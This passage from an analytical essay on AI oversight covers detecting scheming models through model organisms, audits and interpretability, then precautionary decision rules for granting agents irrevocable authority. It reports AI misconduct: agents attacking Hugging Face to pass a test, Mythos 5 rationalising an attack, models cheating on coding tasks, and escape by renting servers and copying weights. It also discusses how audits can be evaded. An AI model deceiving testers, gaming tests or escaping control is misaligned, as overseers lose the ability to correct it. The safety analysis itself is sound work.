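Researchers can also deliberately build a misaligned model, called a *model organism* after the laboratory animals that biologists study. They might train or instruct a model to behave like a schemer, then test their detection methods on it. Unlike with an ordinary model, they already know what the methods should find. Carlsmith also suggests a more cautious version, in which researchers study the ingredients of scheming one at a time, such as a model's awareness of its situation or its concern for the distant future, and never combine them.

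A method that misses a deliberately misaligned model clearly needs work, but catching one is harder to interpret. In Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), Samuel Bowman proposes that people who know every safeguard should try to build a misaligned model that gets past them all. If they fail, he counts that as only "indirect and contingent" evidence of safety, because a model could be misaligned in so many other ways.

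Suppose a method catches 90 percent of the models that researchers have deliberately misaligned. If it also catches 90 percent of the models that became unsafe by accident, a model that passes has a 1.1 percent probability of being unsafe, down from 10 percent before the test. If it catches only 30 percent of the accidentally unsafe models, the probability falls only to 7.2 percent. When the possible loss is 80, this difference doesn't affect whether the overseer should wait and run the test, since waiting is worth 8.2 in the first case and 3.4 in the second. When the possible loss is 200, the difference does affect the decision, because waiting is worth 7 in the first case and nothing in the second.

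Researchers can also look for the wrong signs. In the 2026 experiment with documents about evaluations, they would have missed test awareness if they had searched for it only in written reasoning.

### Reading a model's internal states

All these methods depend on an agent's behaviour. If researchers could read an agent's aims from its internal workings, they might identify a waiting defector that had never defected. This approach is the most direct answer to the problem of a low $d$, and in principle it works even if the agent recognises every test.

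The reasoning a model writes before it acts is the easiest thing to read. Carlsmith compares an agent that writes such reasoning to a company whose staff must write memos explaining every decision. The memos are useful only if they give the real reasons, and he notes that models' written reasoning often doesn't. Written reasoning can also make misconduct look acceptable, as it did with Mythos 5.

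Other methods examine the activity inside the network. Dictionary learning, for example, breaks that activity down into features that people can try to interpret. Bowman cites an auditing trial that Anthropic reported in 2025, in which several independent methods revealed important facts about a model's alignment that ordinary behavioural tests did not readily show. These methods included dictionary learning and prompting the model to speak as a character other than its usual assistant. Bowman describes the trial's conditions as relatively favourable.

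Researchers can also change a model's internal activity and observe how its behavior changes. In 2025, Abdelnabi and Salem steered models' awareness of being tested, and the effect varied from one model to another, so an overseer can't assume that a technique will work the same way on a new model. Carlsmith thinks that even a crude intervention, such as adding random noise to a model's weights, might reveal tendencies the model was hiding.

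He doubts that present methods could rule out something important that nobody had thought to look for. Some aim only at particular facts about a model and seem poorly suited to ruling that out. Others aim at a full mechanical account of how the model works but are still very far from one. There may also be limits in principle, since a superhuman system might think in concepts that people can't understand. Researchers who rely on any of these methods in the decisive case have to assume that a pattern they learned to recognise in the laboratory will mean the same thing in an agent that really could take over.

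### Carlsmith's difficulties and his reasons for hope

Carlsmith lists five sub-challenges that make it harder to get safe behaviour in dangerous situations by training and testing in safe ones:

- People may be unable to judge whether an AI is behaving well, even in a safe test.
- They may recognise bad behaviour but be unable to train it away, as with today's models, which users can still talk out of their safety rules.
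- Some situations are unavailable for testing. Nobody can observe how an AI would act after a cure for cancer until there is one, and tasks that take months are too slow to repeat often.
- The AI may be working against the people who test it.
- Nobody understands its internal workings well.

He treats some of these problems as more serious than others. A developer who accidentally rewards an AI for cheating may end up with an AI that cheats, but not necessarily one that would take over the world. There is much less room for error if the AI is actively deceiving people. He thinks the rest would be far easier if developers could rule out that deception. They could study how the AI responds to new situations without worrying that it was faking its responses, and they could use its help in the research.

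He is hopeful mainly because experiments on AI are so much easier than experiments on people. Psychologists' experiments are slow and expensive, and ethical rules limit them, yet people trust one another with a great deal on the basis of behaviour alone. Researchers can test an AI far more thoroughly than anyone has ever tested a head of state, and can also change it. He thinks they may fairly soon trust an AI of roughly human ability more than they would trust a human to refuse world domination. He admits that this is the easier standard, because many people would abuse absolute power. An AI could be more trustworthy than most of them and still be too dangerous.

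Carlsmith gives another reason in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, which he wrote on his own behalf shortly before joining Anthropic. Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to end up with strange drives whose full satisfaction would leave nothing that humans value. Carlsmith replies that an AI doesn't have to want exactly what people want if it reliably refuses to go rogue. Someone with a strict rule against lying won't tell a lie now even to avoid telling five later. An AI with a similar rule against seizing power could have quite odd aims and still be safe.

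He also finds some comfort in how well current models behave in situations outside their training. Image classifiers, for example, misidentify some altered pictures that no human would, but they are reliable enough to use. In his view, anyone who counts bad behaviour in new situations as evidence that alignment is hard should count good behaviour as evidence that it is easier. By the same rule, the incidents of 2026 are some evidence that it is harder. But they fit his observation that models have so far misbehaved mostly for reasons people can recognise, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to pass a test. He still calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on AIs that are smarter than people and have alien drives, and he thinks anyone who has to should stop as soon as possible.

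### The Moon and the satellite

Carlsmith mentions the Moon landing as a complex engineering task that people got right on the first safety-critical attempt. They had done a lot of lower-stakes work first. In May 1969, two months before the landing, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lunar module to about 15 kilometres above the surface and came back. NASA had therefore rehearsed almost every stage of the journey.

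The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has used the same example to make the opposite point. In its analogy, which the Future of Life Institute presents, getting a rocket off the ground is different from steering it to a particular spot on the Moon, which may require a separate body of theory that engineers don't need just to leave the Earth. By the time of Apollo, people had known the laws governing the last 15 kilometres for centuries. Developers have no comparable theory for predicting how an AI will behave once it has a decisive opportunity.

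A commenter on the exchange between Yudkowsky and Shlegeris compares testing satellites with testing cars. Car makers learn a lot from crash tests because the cars they sell are almost exact copies of the ones they crash. Satellite engineers can put parts in a vacuum chamber, but they can't easily reproduce weightlessness, several kinds of radiation and years of wear all at once. Many satellites fail, though many work the first time.

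The commenter then imagines a satellite with an external switch between "test mode" and "launch mode", which run significantly different code. The engineers must test it in test mode and launch it in launch mode. An AI that knows whether it has a genuine opportunity to take over would put its developers in a similar position.

This describes a waiting defector well. But an AI runs on the same weights in a test as in a real situation, and a loyal one would have no launch mode. The comparison also suggests examining a model's internal states. Engineers with such a satellite would read the launch-mode code without running it, and researchers hope to do roughly the same with a model.

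Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this could work in principle. With a good enough theory of how an AI thinks, they write, researchers could predict what state it would enter if it really could take over, and induce something similar in the laboratory. They object that only that theory would link the laboratory to the real case, where nobody could test it. If the AI had built successors, researchers would also need a theory of how minds change from one generation to the next. The same problem applies to having several superintelligences police one another, since people would get only one attempt to make it work.

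This objection applies to every method in this section, because each one rests on an assumption about how the decisive case resembles the others. But some theories are better tested than others, even if none has been tested in the decisive case. A theory that correctly predicted how an agent would behave after a dozen quite different changes would deserve more confidence than one that had predicted nothing. Following Carlsmith's advice to keep gains in capability separate from new dangerous options would also require less of the theory.

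The remaining dispute is whether the decisive case has any important features that researchers can't study in a safe version first. Carlsmith thinks this is quite possible. He isn't sure there is any principled way to find out beforehand, and says that some stepping into the unknown may be unavoidable.

### Catching and fixing misalignment

Bowman proposes a way to proceed without such a theory. He expects AI that could automate much of AI research to arrive within a few years, before anyone properly understands alignment. Under his proposal, developers would set up many largely independent ways of detecting misalignment and fix whatever they find, much as bumpers along a bowling lane keep a badly aimed ball out of the gutter.

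The developer trains a model, then audits it with many methods at once. If warning signs appear, staff look for the cause, go back to an earlier stage of training, and try again. They repeat this until the model appears to be aligned, and keep monitoring it after release. Anthropic did something like this on a small scale with Claude 3.7, when it tested partly trained versions and found them cheating on coding tasks. It adjusted the training, which partly fixed the problem.

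Repeating the cycle too often can defeat its purpose. Suppose each of six independent methods has an even chance of missing an unsafe model, so all six miss it about 1.6 percent of the time. If retraining never fixes the underlying problem, the chance that an unsafe model gets through at some point in 20 attempts is about 27 percent. With only two methods, it is 76 percent after five attempts. Bowman thinks a developer with excellent versions of all his proposed methods might safely repeat the cycle thousands of times, but with two or three, even a handful of attempts could end in failure. Carlsmith notes that a developer can reduce the danger by using a detection method only to check a finished model, and never as a training signal.

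The proposal depends above all on the assumption that if a model is misaligned enough to cause irreversible harm, some known technique can reveal this before the harm occurs. Bowman wrote in 2025 that there had been essentially no natural cases of misalignment that thorough testing clearly couldn't have caught. Mythos 5 may not be an exception, since AISI's simulated challenges exposed its conduct. But AISI ran them only after the model had attacked a real person, so even when a suitable test exists, people may not think to run it in time.

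When an opportunity is correctable, discovering a fault late can still be useful, because people can withdraw the model, retrain it and look for the same fault in others. Each of these steps requires that they still control the model. If a misaligned agent passes all the audits and then successfully takes a decisive opportunity, monitoring after release may record what happened, but nobody can go back to an earlier stage of training. The detection methods therefore have to work before an agent gets its first decisive opportunity, and Bowman's proposal is in effect a plan to raise $d$ by then.

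Bowman limits the proposal to AIs of roughly human-expert ability. A substantially superhuman model might find ways past the safeguards that no human tester would have imagined, so passing the audits would no longer be good evidence that it was aligned. He hopes that by the time such models exist, developers will have trustworthy AIs to speed up safety research. He also says the plan works only if competition and regulation leave developers enough time to keep retraining until a model is demonstrably safe.

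## Precautionary rules for permissions that cannot be taken back

Overseers have to decide now what agents may do, however well the methods in the previous section work. Some permissions would give an agent authority that nobody could revoke, and overseers may have little evidence about how the agent would use it. They can still weigh the expected gain against the expected loss, as with any other permission, but some writers on risk think irreversible decisions need a stricter rule.

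### How strong the evidence has to be

As an earlier section showed, if $G$ is the gain from a safe agent and $L$ the loss from an unsafe one, the probability that the agent is unsafe has to be below

$$\frac{G}{G+L}.$$

The next table shows this limit for a gain of 10.

| Loss if the agent is unsafe | Highest acceptable probability that it is unsafe |
|---|---|
| 80 | 11% |
| 1,000 | 0.99% |
| 100,000 | 0.01% |
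| 10,000,000 | 0.0001% |

The limit falls steadily as the loss grows. The overseer makes the same calculation for decisive and correctable opportunities, but a decisive one requires much better evidence. In the earlier mixed group, even endless restraint could justify accepting a loss of at most 225, so no record of good behaviour would meet the second standard in the table.

The overseer also has to measure the gain, $G$, as what irrevocable authority adds to the best arrangement that the overseer could still revoke. Suppose an agent with permanent control of a power grid would be worth 10, or 9 if engineers kept a manual override that made an unsafe agent harmless. Making the control permanent then adds only 1, so with a loss of 1,000 the limit falls from about 1 percent to about 0.1 percent.

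An overseer who considers each permission separately can easily underestimate the loss. A hundred permissions that each carry an independent 0.5 percent risk would all pass a limit of 0.99 percent, but the chance of at least one disaster is about 39 percent. A decisive failure would also end the gains from all the other permissions, so $L$ should include those lost gains.

An infinite loss would put irrevocable permissions in a separate category, because the highest acceptable probability would then be zero, and no evidence can make a probability exactly zero. But if refusing the authority also carried some tiny chance of an infinite loss, both choices would have an infinitely negative expected value, and the overseer couldn't use the calculation to choose between them. The other way to create a separate category is not to use probabilities, or at least not exact ones.

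### Rules for when the probabilities are missing

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes several motives for precautionary rules, including moral concern for future generations and the need to choose rationally when nobody can assign probabilities. The best-known version, in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, says that if serious or irreversible damage threatens, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason for "postponing cost-effective measures" to prevent it.

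In *The Paralyzing Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) calls weak versions like this one sensible. These require only that regulators not demand decisive evidence of harm before they act. An overseer who compares expected gains and losses already accepts this, since even a 2 percent chance that an agent is unsafe can be enough to refuse it authority. Stronger versions require precautions whenever people can't rule out serious harm. Sunstein (2003) gives "better safe than sorry" as the catchphrase for the general idea.

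Sunstein has also proposed a principle specifically for irreversible harm. *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein, 2006) recommends that when regulators don't know how large or likely such a harm is, they should pay a premium to keep things as they are while they learn more. This buys them an "option" to prevent the harm later.

Waiting is worthwhile only if the overseer will learn enough from it. In the authority example, the overseer should give up at most $8d - 1$ for the chance to wait, where $d$ is the early-defection rate, and nothing if $d$ is 0.125 or less. If the possible loss is 1,000 instead of 80, the overseer should refuse for now whatever $d$ is. Being able to decide again later then has value only if $d$ is above 0.91. Below that, Sunstein's principle amounts to a permanent refusal, unless a better kind of evidence becomes available.

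The later paper *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) distinguishes two reasons for caring about irreversibility. One is the value of staying flexible, and the other is the distinctive, perhaps unique, nature of what people would lose. The second reason doesn't depend on learning anything. Someone who thinks that nothing could compensate people for losing control of their future has a reason to withhold a decisive permission even if $d$ is zero. That person still has to say how much risk of such a loss is acceptable, if any.

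One rule that needs no probabilities at all is *maximin*, which tells people to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Applied everywhere, it would be absurd, since nobody would ever cross a road. The philosopher John Rawls therefore limited it to cases that meet three conditions, and Stephen Gardiner used these in 2006 to build a core version of the precautionary principle:

- people have no reliable basis for estimating probabilities;
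- they care relatively little about what they could gain beyond the outcome that the cautious option guarantees;
- the other options have outcomes that they could not accept.

The last condition is easy to meet when an agent could disempower everyone. The first is only partly met, because an overseer usually has some evidence, such as how often the training method has produced agents that misbehave. The case for maximin then depends on the second condition. The power company that can get 9 of the 10 without giving up its override has little reason to risk an unacceptable outcome for the last 1. A hospital that could save many more patients only by giving an agent irrevocable control would care a great deal about the difference, so the argument for maximin would be much weaker.

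*There is no core to precaution* disputes that Gardiner's principle captures what people mean by precaution. It describes various precautionary practices in navigational systems and concludes that no single decision rule covers them all. Something similar may be true of AI agents, where keeping a manual override and requiring a second signature are both precautions but neither is a form of maximin.

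A more moderate approach allows probabilities to be imprecise. Quasi-option value is the value of being able to use later information after postponing an irreversible step. *Quasi-option value and hard uncertainty* (Basili, 1998) extends it to people who can't give exact odds, using weights that need not add up to one to represent their beliefs. For example, an overseer might be confident that there is at least an 85 percent chance that an agent is safe and at least a 5 percent chance that it is unsafe. The missing 10 percent represents what the overseer doesn't know.

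A cautious overseer could assign that missing 10 percent to whichever outcome is worse. Granting the authority now is then worth $1 + 0.85 \times 10 - 0.15 \times 80 = -2.5$, compared with 2 for an overseer with an exact estimate of 10 percent. Waiting and learning the truth is worth 8.5. Waiting without learning is worth 0, because the overseer would refuse. The chance to learn is therefore worth 8.5, compared with 8 for the overseer with an exact estimate.

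This overseer acts as if certain that the risk is 15 percent, so imprecision also raises the standard only gradually. With a possible loss of 1,000, the top of the range would have to be below 0.99 percent. If the overseer knew nothing, the range would run from 0 to 100 percent and the rule would become maximin. Most overseers know something about the risk but not the exact odds, so they can use a narrower range.

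People could also give some of the missing weight to the better outcome. In the two-period model of *Optimists, Pessimists, and the Precautionary Principle*, the principle applies more often when decision-makers are moderately optimistic and when research reduces uncertainty more. The effect of moderate optimism is plausible because extreme optimists and extreme pessimists may each make the same choice whatever they expect to learn.

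### When expecting to learn favours less caution now

For all-or-nothing choices like the one in the authority example, an overseer who expects better information should be more cautious in the meantime, as Arrow and Fisher's result suggests. This does not always hold for steps whose size the overseer can adjust, which include some of the irreversible steps that overseers take with agents.

Suppose agents learn a little more about an overseer's security each time the overseer gives them more access, and nobody can make them forget it. They become dangerous if their total access over two years passes a limit, which is equally likely to be 1 unit or 3. Passing it would be disastrous. Each year's benefit is the square root of the access granted that year, so a given total brings the most benefit when it is split evenly between the two years.

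An overseer who will never learn the limit has to assume that it is 1, and grants half a unit each year. An overseer who will know the limit by the second year should grant about 0.68 units in the first. They can cut back to 0.32 in the second year if the limit is low, and there is an even chance that they can grant much more. Because they expect to have more to use later, they have less reason to save. The second overseer should therefore be less cautious in the first year, even though access is irreversible and they will soon know the limit.

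Larry Epstein gave a general test for such cases in 1980. It depends on how much a slightly larger first step would raise or lower what people can expect later, and how that amount varies with their beliefs. Better information makes their later beliefs more extreme in one direction or the other. If the amount is a concave function of beliefs, this spreading lowers its average, so the best first step is smaller. If the function is convex, the best first step is larger. If it is neither, the test gives no answer.

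Epstein's conditions give no answer for climate change. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of warming meets neither of them. In the working-paper version, they also adapted an empirical model of warming and found that, for most of the values they tried, a society that expects to learn more about the damage should cut emissions less now than one that doesn't.

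Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, worked out when expecting to learn more justifies earlier prevention. They compare two societies that consume a product that may be toxic, where the damage depends on total consumption over time. Both face the same risk, but only one expects scientists to learn more about it. That society can adjust its later consumption to the evidence, so it expects to be better off and has less reason to limit consumption now. But its later consumption will also vary more, which gives it a reason to consume less now.

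The balance depends on two properties of the function $v$ that measures how much people value consumption. Risk aversion, $A = -v''/v'$, measures how strongly they dislike uncertainty. Prudence, $P = -v'''/v''$, measures how much more they save when the future becomes less certain. In the cases that Gollier and colleagues analyse, better information leads to less consumption now if

$$P > 2A.$$

For a common type of utility function, in which people's attitude to risk depends on the proportion of their wealth at stake, $A = \rho/x$ and $P = (\rho+1)/x$, where $x$ is consumption and $\rho$ measures relative risk aversion. The condition then becomes $\rho + 1 > 2\rho$, or $\rho < 1$. Published estimates of $\rho$ range from 0.1 to 100, so it could be above or below 1. Surprisingly, greater risk aversion can weaken the case for early precautions, because very risk-averse people also gain the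 most from knowing that they can adjust later.

Irreversibility makes society more cautious when the condition holds. In one simulation by Gollier and colleagues, with $\rho$ at 0.5, better information reduced current consumption from 10 to 4 if society could later remove what had accumulated, and to less than 2 if it couldn't. With $\rho$ at 2, the two effects worked against each other, and the result depended on how good the information was.

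Narain and colleagues dispute that conditions like this one are strictly necessary. They also point out that the cautious choice can be the larger step. In one of Epstein's examples, a firm has to buy machinery before it knows what its product will sell for, but can hire workers afterwards. If workers can't easily replace machines, a firm that expects to learn the price should buy more machinery. Epstein counted this as a failure of the irreversibility effect. Narain and colleagues reply that buying more machinery is the flexible choice because it gives this firm a wider range of possible output. An overseer might likewise gain flexibility by giving an agent a new permission, such as access to logs so that the agent can watch other agents.

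Several effects can therefore support precaution. Gollier and Treich's *Precautionary principle* lists irreversibility, the precautionary saving described above, and a dislike of unknown odds. In other work, they say that the general advice to preserve flexibility under uncertainty has a weak economic basis, because other effects can oppose it. So an overseer can't rely on Arrow and Fisher's result when deciding how quickly to extend access.

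### When refusing also has irreversible effects

Holding back can also close off options, as in the earlier example of climate policy. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) studies the tension between emitting less now, in case the damage is permanent, and investing less in pollution controls, in case the money is wasted.

*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) shows how strongly a policy's unrecoverable cost can favor delay. In its basic model, a government can permanently stop emissions of a pollutant at a cost it can't recover, and the harm from each unit of pollution changes unpredictably. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would have the government act once the expected benefit covers the cost. Pindyck finds that it should wait until the harm is higher by the same kind of multiple, $\beta/(\beta-1)$, that applies to a firm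 with a real option to invest. The more uncertain the future harm, the longer the government should wait. Whether this reason to wait outweighs the risk of irreversible environmental damage is an empirical question.

For an overseer, the equivalent is a benefit that refusing the authority would lose for good. A hospital that won't let an agent run its intensive care unit may lose patients whom the agent would have saved, and no later change of policy will bring them back. If refusing causes a permanent loss of $W$, the overseer should grant the authority when $(1-u)G - uL$ is greater than $-W$, where $u$ is the probability that the agent is unsafe. The limit becomes

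$$u < \frac{G+W}{G+L}.$$

| Permanent loss from refusing | Highest acceptable probability that the agent is unsafe, if the gain is 10 and the loss is 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99% |
| 10 | 2% |
| 100 | 11% |
| 500 | 50% |

The case for refusing is weaker if refusing causes losses, though only a very large loss changes the answer much. Losses during a delay similarly weaken the case for waiting. In the original authority example, if each period of waiting causes a permanent loss of 3, waiting is better than granting only if $d$ is above 0.5, rather than 0.125.

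But the two sides aren't usually equal, because an overseer who refuses this year can usually still grant the authority next year. If a hospital's agent can recommend treatments while doctors keep the final decision, $W$ is only the number of additional patients whom irrevocable control would have saved, which may be close to zero. A competitor's lead this year also isn't necessarily permanent, so a developer who argues that refusing will let a competitor get ahead may be exaggerating $W$.

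### Whether precaution forbids everything

Sunstein called precaution "paralyzing" because almost every choice carries some risk, including taking precautions. A principle that forbids any action that might cause serious harm therefore forbids regulation along with everything else. Neil Manson raised a similar problem in 2002 for rules that demand precautions against every possible catastrophe, since the precautions themselves could conceivably lead to one. For example, someone can always imagine that refusing an agent control of the power grid will cause a blackout that starts a war.

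One reply is to ignore outcomes that are too far-fetched. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster describes several versions of this requirement. Gardiner considers only "realistic outcomes", Henry Shue has an "anti-paranoia requirement", and others borrow the principle that the law doesn't concern itself with trifles. This rules out the war, but deciding what counts as realistic takes at least a rough probability. A fixed cut-off is also easy to get around. If an overseer ignores any risk below 1 in 10,000, a developer could divide one risky permission into 100 smaller ones that each fall just under the cut-off, for a total risk of about 1 percent.

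A narrower rule avoids most of the problem. Under this rule, an overseer refuses to grant irrevocable authority whenever a revocable arrangement would do nearly as well. This doesn't forbid everything, because the revocable arrangement is always permitted, and it doesn't require the overseer to prevent every conceivable disaster. The rule doesn't settle cases where refusing would itself cause a comparable permanent loss. The overseer then has to go back to comparing probabilities, however rough.

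Gollier and colleagues mention one reason to have a fixed rule even if the overseer could calculate the expected value. Precaution could protect society against decision-makers who take advantage of knowing more than everyone else. Suppose a developer would receive the whole gain of 10 from an agent but bear only 100 of the possible loss of 1,000. The developer could accept a 9 percent risk that the agent is unsafe, while society as a whole should accept less than 1 percent. If outsiders can't check the developer's estimate of the risk, a rule that doesn't depend on that estimate will protect them better. In *Optimists, Pessimists, and the Precautionary Principle*, elected decision-makers also apply the principle less often than would be best for society.

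Fixed rules can also be abused. Gollier and Treich warn that people can use the precautionary principle for demagogy or protectionism, and a large AI developer could similarly call for precautions that mainly burden its smaller competitors. In *Justifying the Precautionary Principle as a political principle*, Bermejo-Luque and Rodríguez-Alcázar defend precaution on political rather than moral grounds, as an expression of what contemporary societies wish to avoid. This justification suits decisive opportunities better than it suits most risks, because many of the people who would lose control have no dealings with the developer.

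### Making agents ask first

The most common precaution against an irreversible act is to make the agent ask a person before doing it. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that current evaluations discourage asking. Many benchmarks reward only finished tasks, so an agent that correctly guesses a missing record number scores as well as one that checked. Some benchmarks for web agents give zero both to an agent that stops and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. The paper cites several failures, including an agent that deleted a whole database table when someone asked it to "get rid of" one record.

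They propose that software around the agent should block its next action in any of three situations:

- the agent lacks information that the action requires;
- it can't confirm something that the action depends on;
- the action would create a binding commitment or a high-impact change that nobody has specifically approved.

In the last situation, the agent has to explain the consequences and wait for explicit approval. Policy defines in advance which tools count as high-impact, so the agent doesn't judge this itself. This is sensible after the 2026 incidents, in which Mythos 5 produced one bad argument after another that its target wasn't real.

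Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested this in 144 scenarios with models from seven families. The software blocked 87.5 to 91 percent of hazardous actions and scored 75 to 92 percent for usability when the action was authorised. Developers can accept lower usability to block more hazardous actions, or the reverse. Blocking about 90 percent is a large improvement for correctable actions, because people can repair most of the damage from the rest.

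The software has to be more reliable when the act is decisive. Suppose an agent has a 10 percent chance of being unsafe, and that granting it the authority gains 10 if it is safe and loses 1,000 if it commits an unsafe act that the software misses. The expected gain is 9. The expected loss is 100 multiplied by the share of unsafe acts missed, so the software has to stop more than 91 percent of them. The best result in the tests only reaches that threshold, before subtracting the useful work that the software also blocks. The test scenarios also mostly involve agents that are too eager to finish a task. An agent trying to get past the software might succeed much more often.

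The person who approves an agent's request has as little evidence about the agent as everyone else. A request to delete a table is fairly easy to judge, but a request to change how a company stores its credentials may look routine even if it would let the agent lock everyone out. Approval helps most when the act itself is visibly dangerous, and much less when the danger lies in what the agent would do afterwards.

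The proposal doesn't set a separate standard for permissions that nobody could revoke. It treats binding commitments and other high-impact changes the same way, and its rule applies to each act by an agent that already has access, not to the decision to give it access. The changes that OpenAI and AISI made after their incidents also depend on people remaining in control. For example, OpenAI's 30-minute rule for severe alerts is useless against an agent that staff can no longer pause.

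The overseer would have to apply a separate standard before granting an irrevocable permission, because an agent that can switch off the approval system no longer needs anyone's approval. The overseer could start with the permissions that protect its ability to intervene, such as control over credentials, backups, monitoring and shutdown, and refuse to hand over any of them irrevocably if a revocable arrangement would do nearly as well. But a list of individual permissions would miss some cases. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian cite research in which tool calls that were safe on their own caused harm when an agent chained them together. An agent that can rent servers and copy its weights may be able to escape, although neither permission alone would be enough. The overseer would therefore have to check each new permission in combination with everything the agent can already do.
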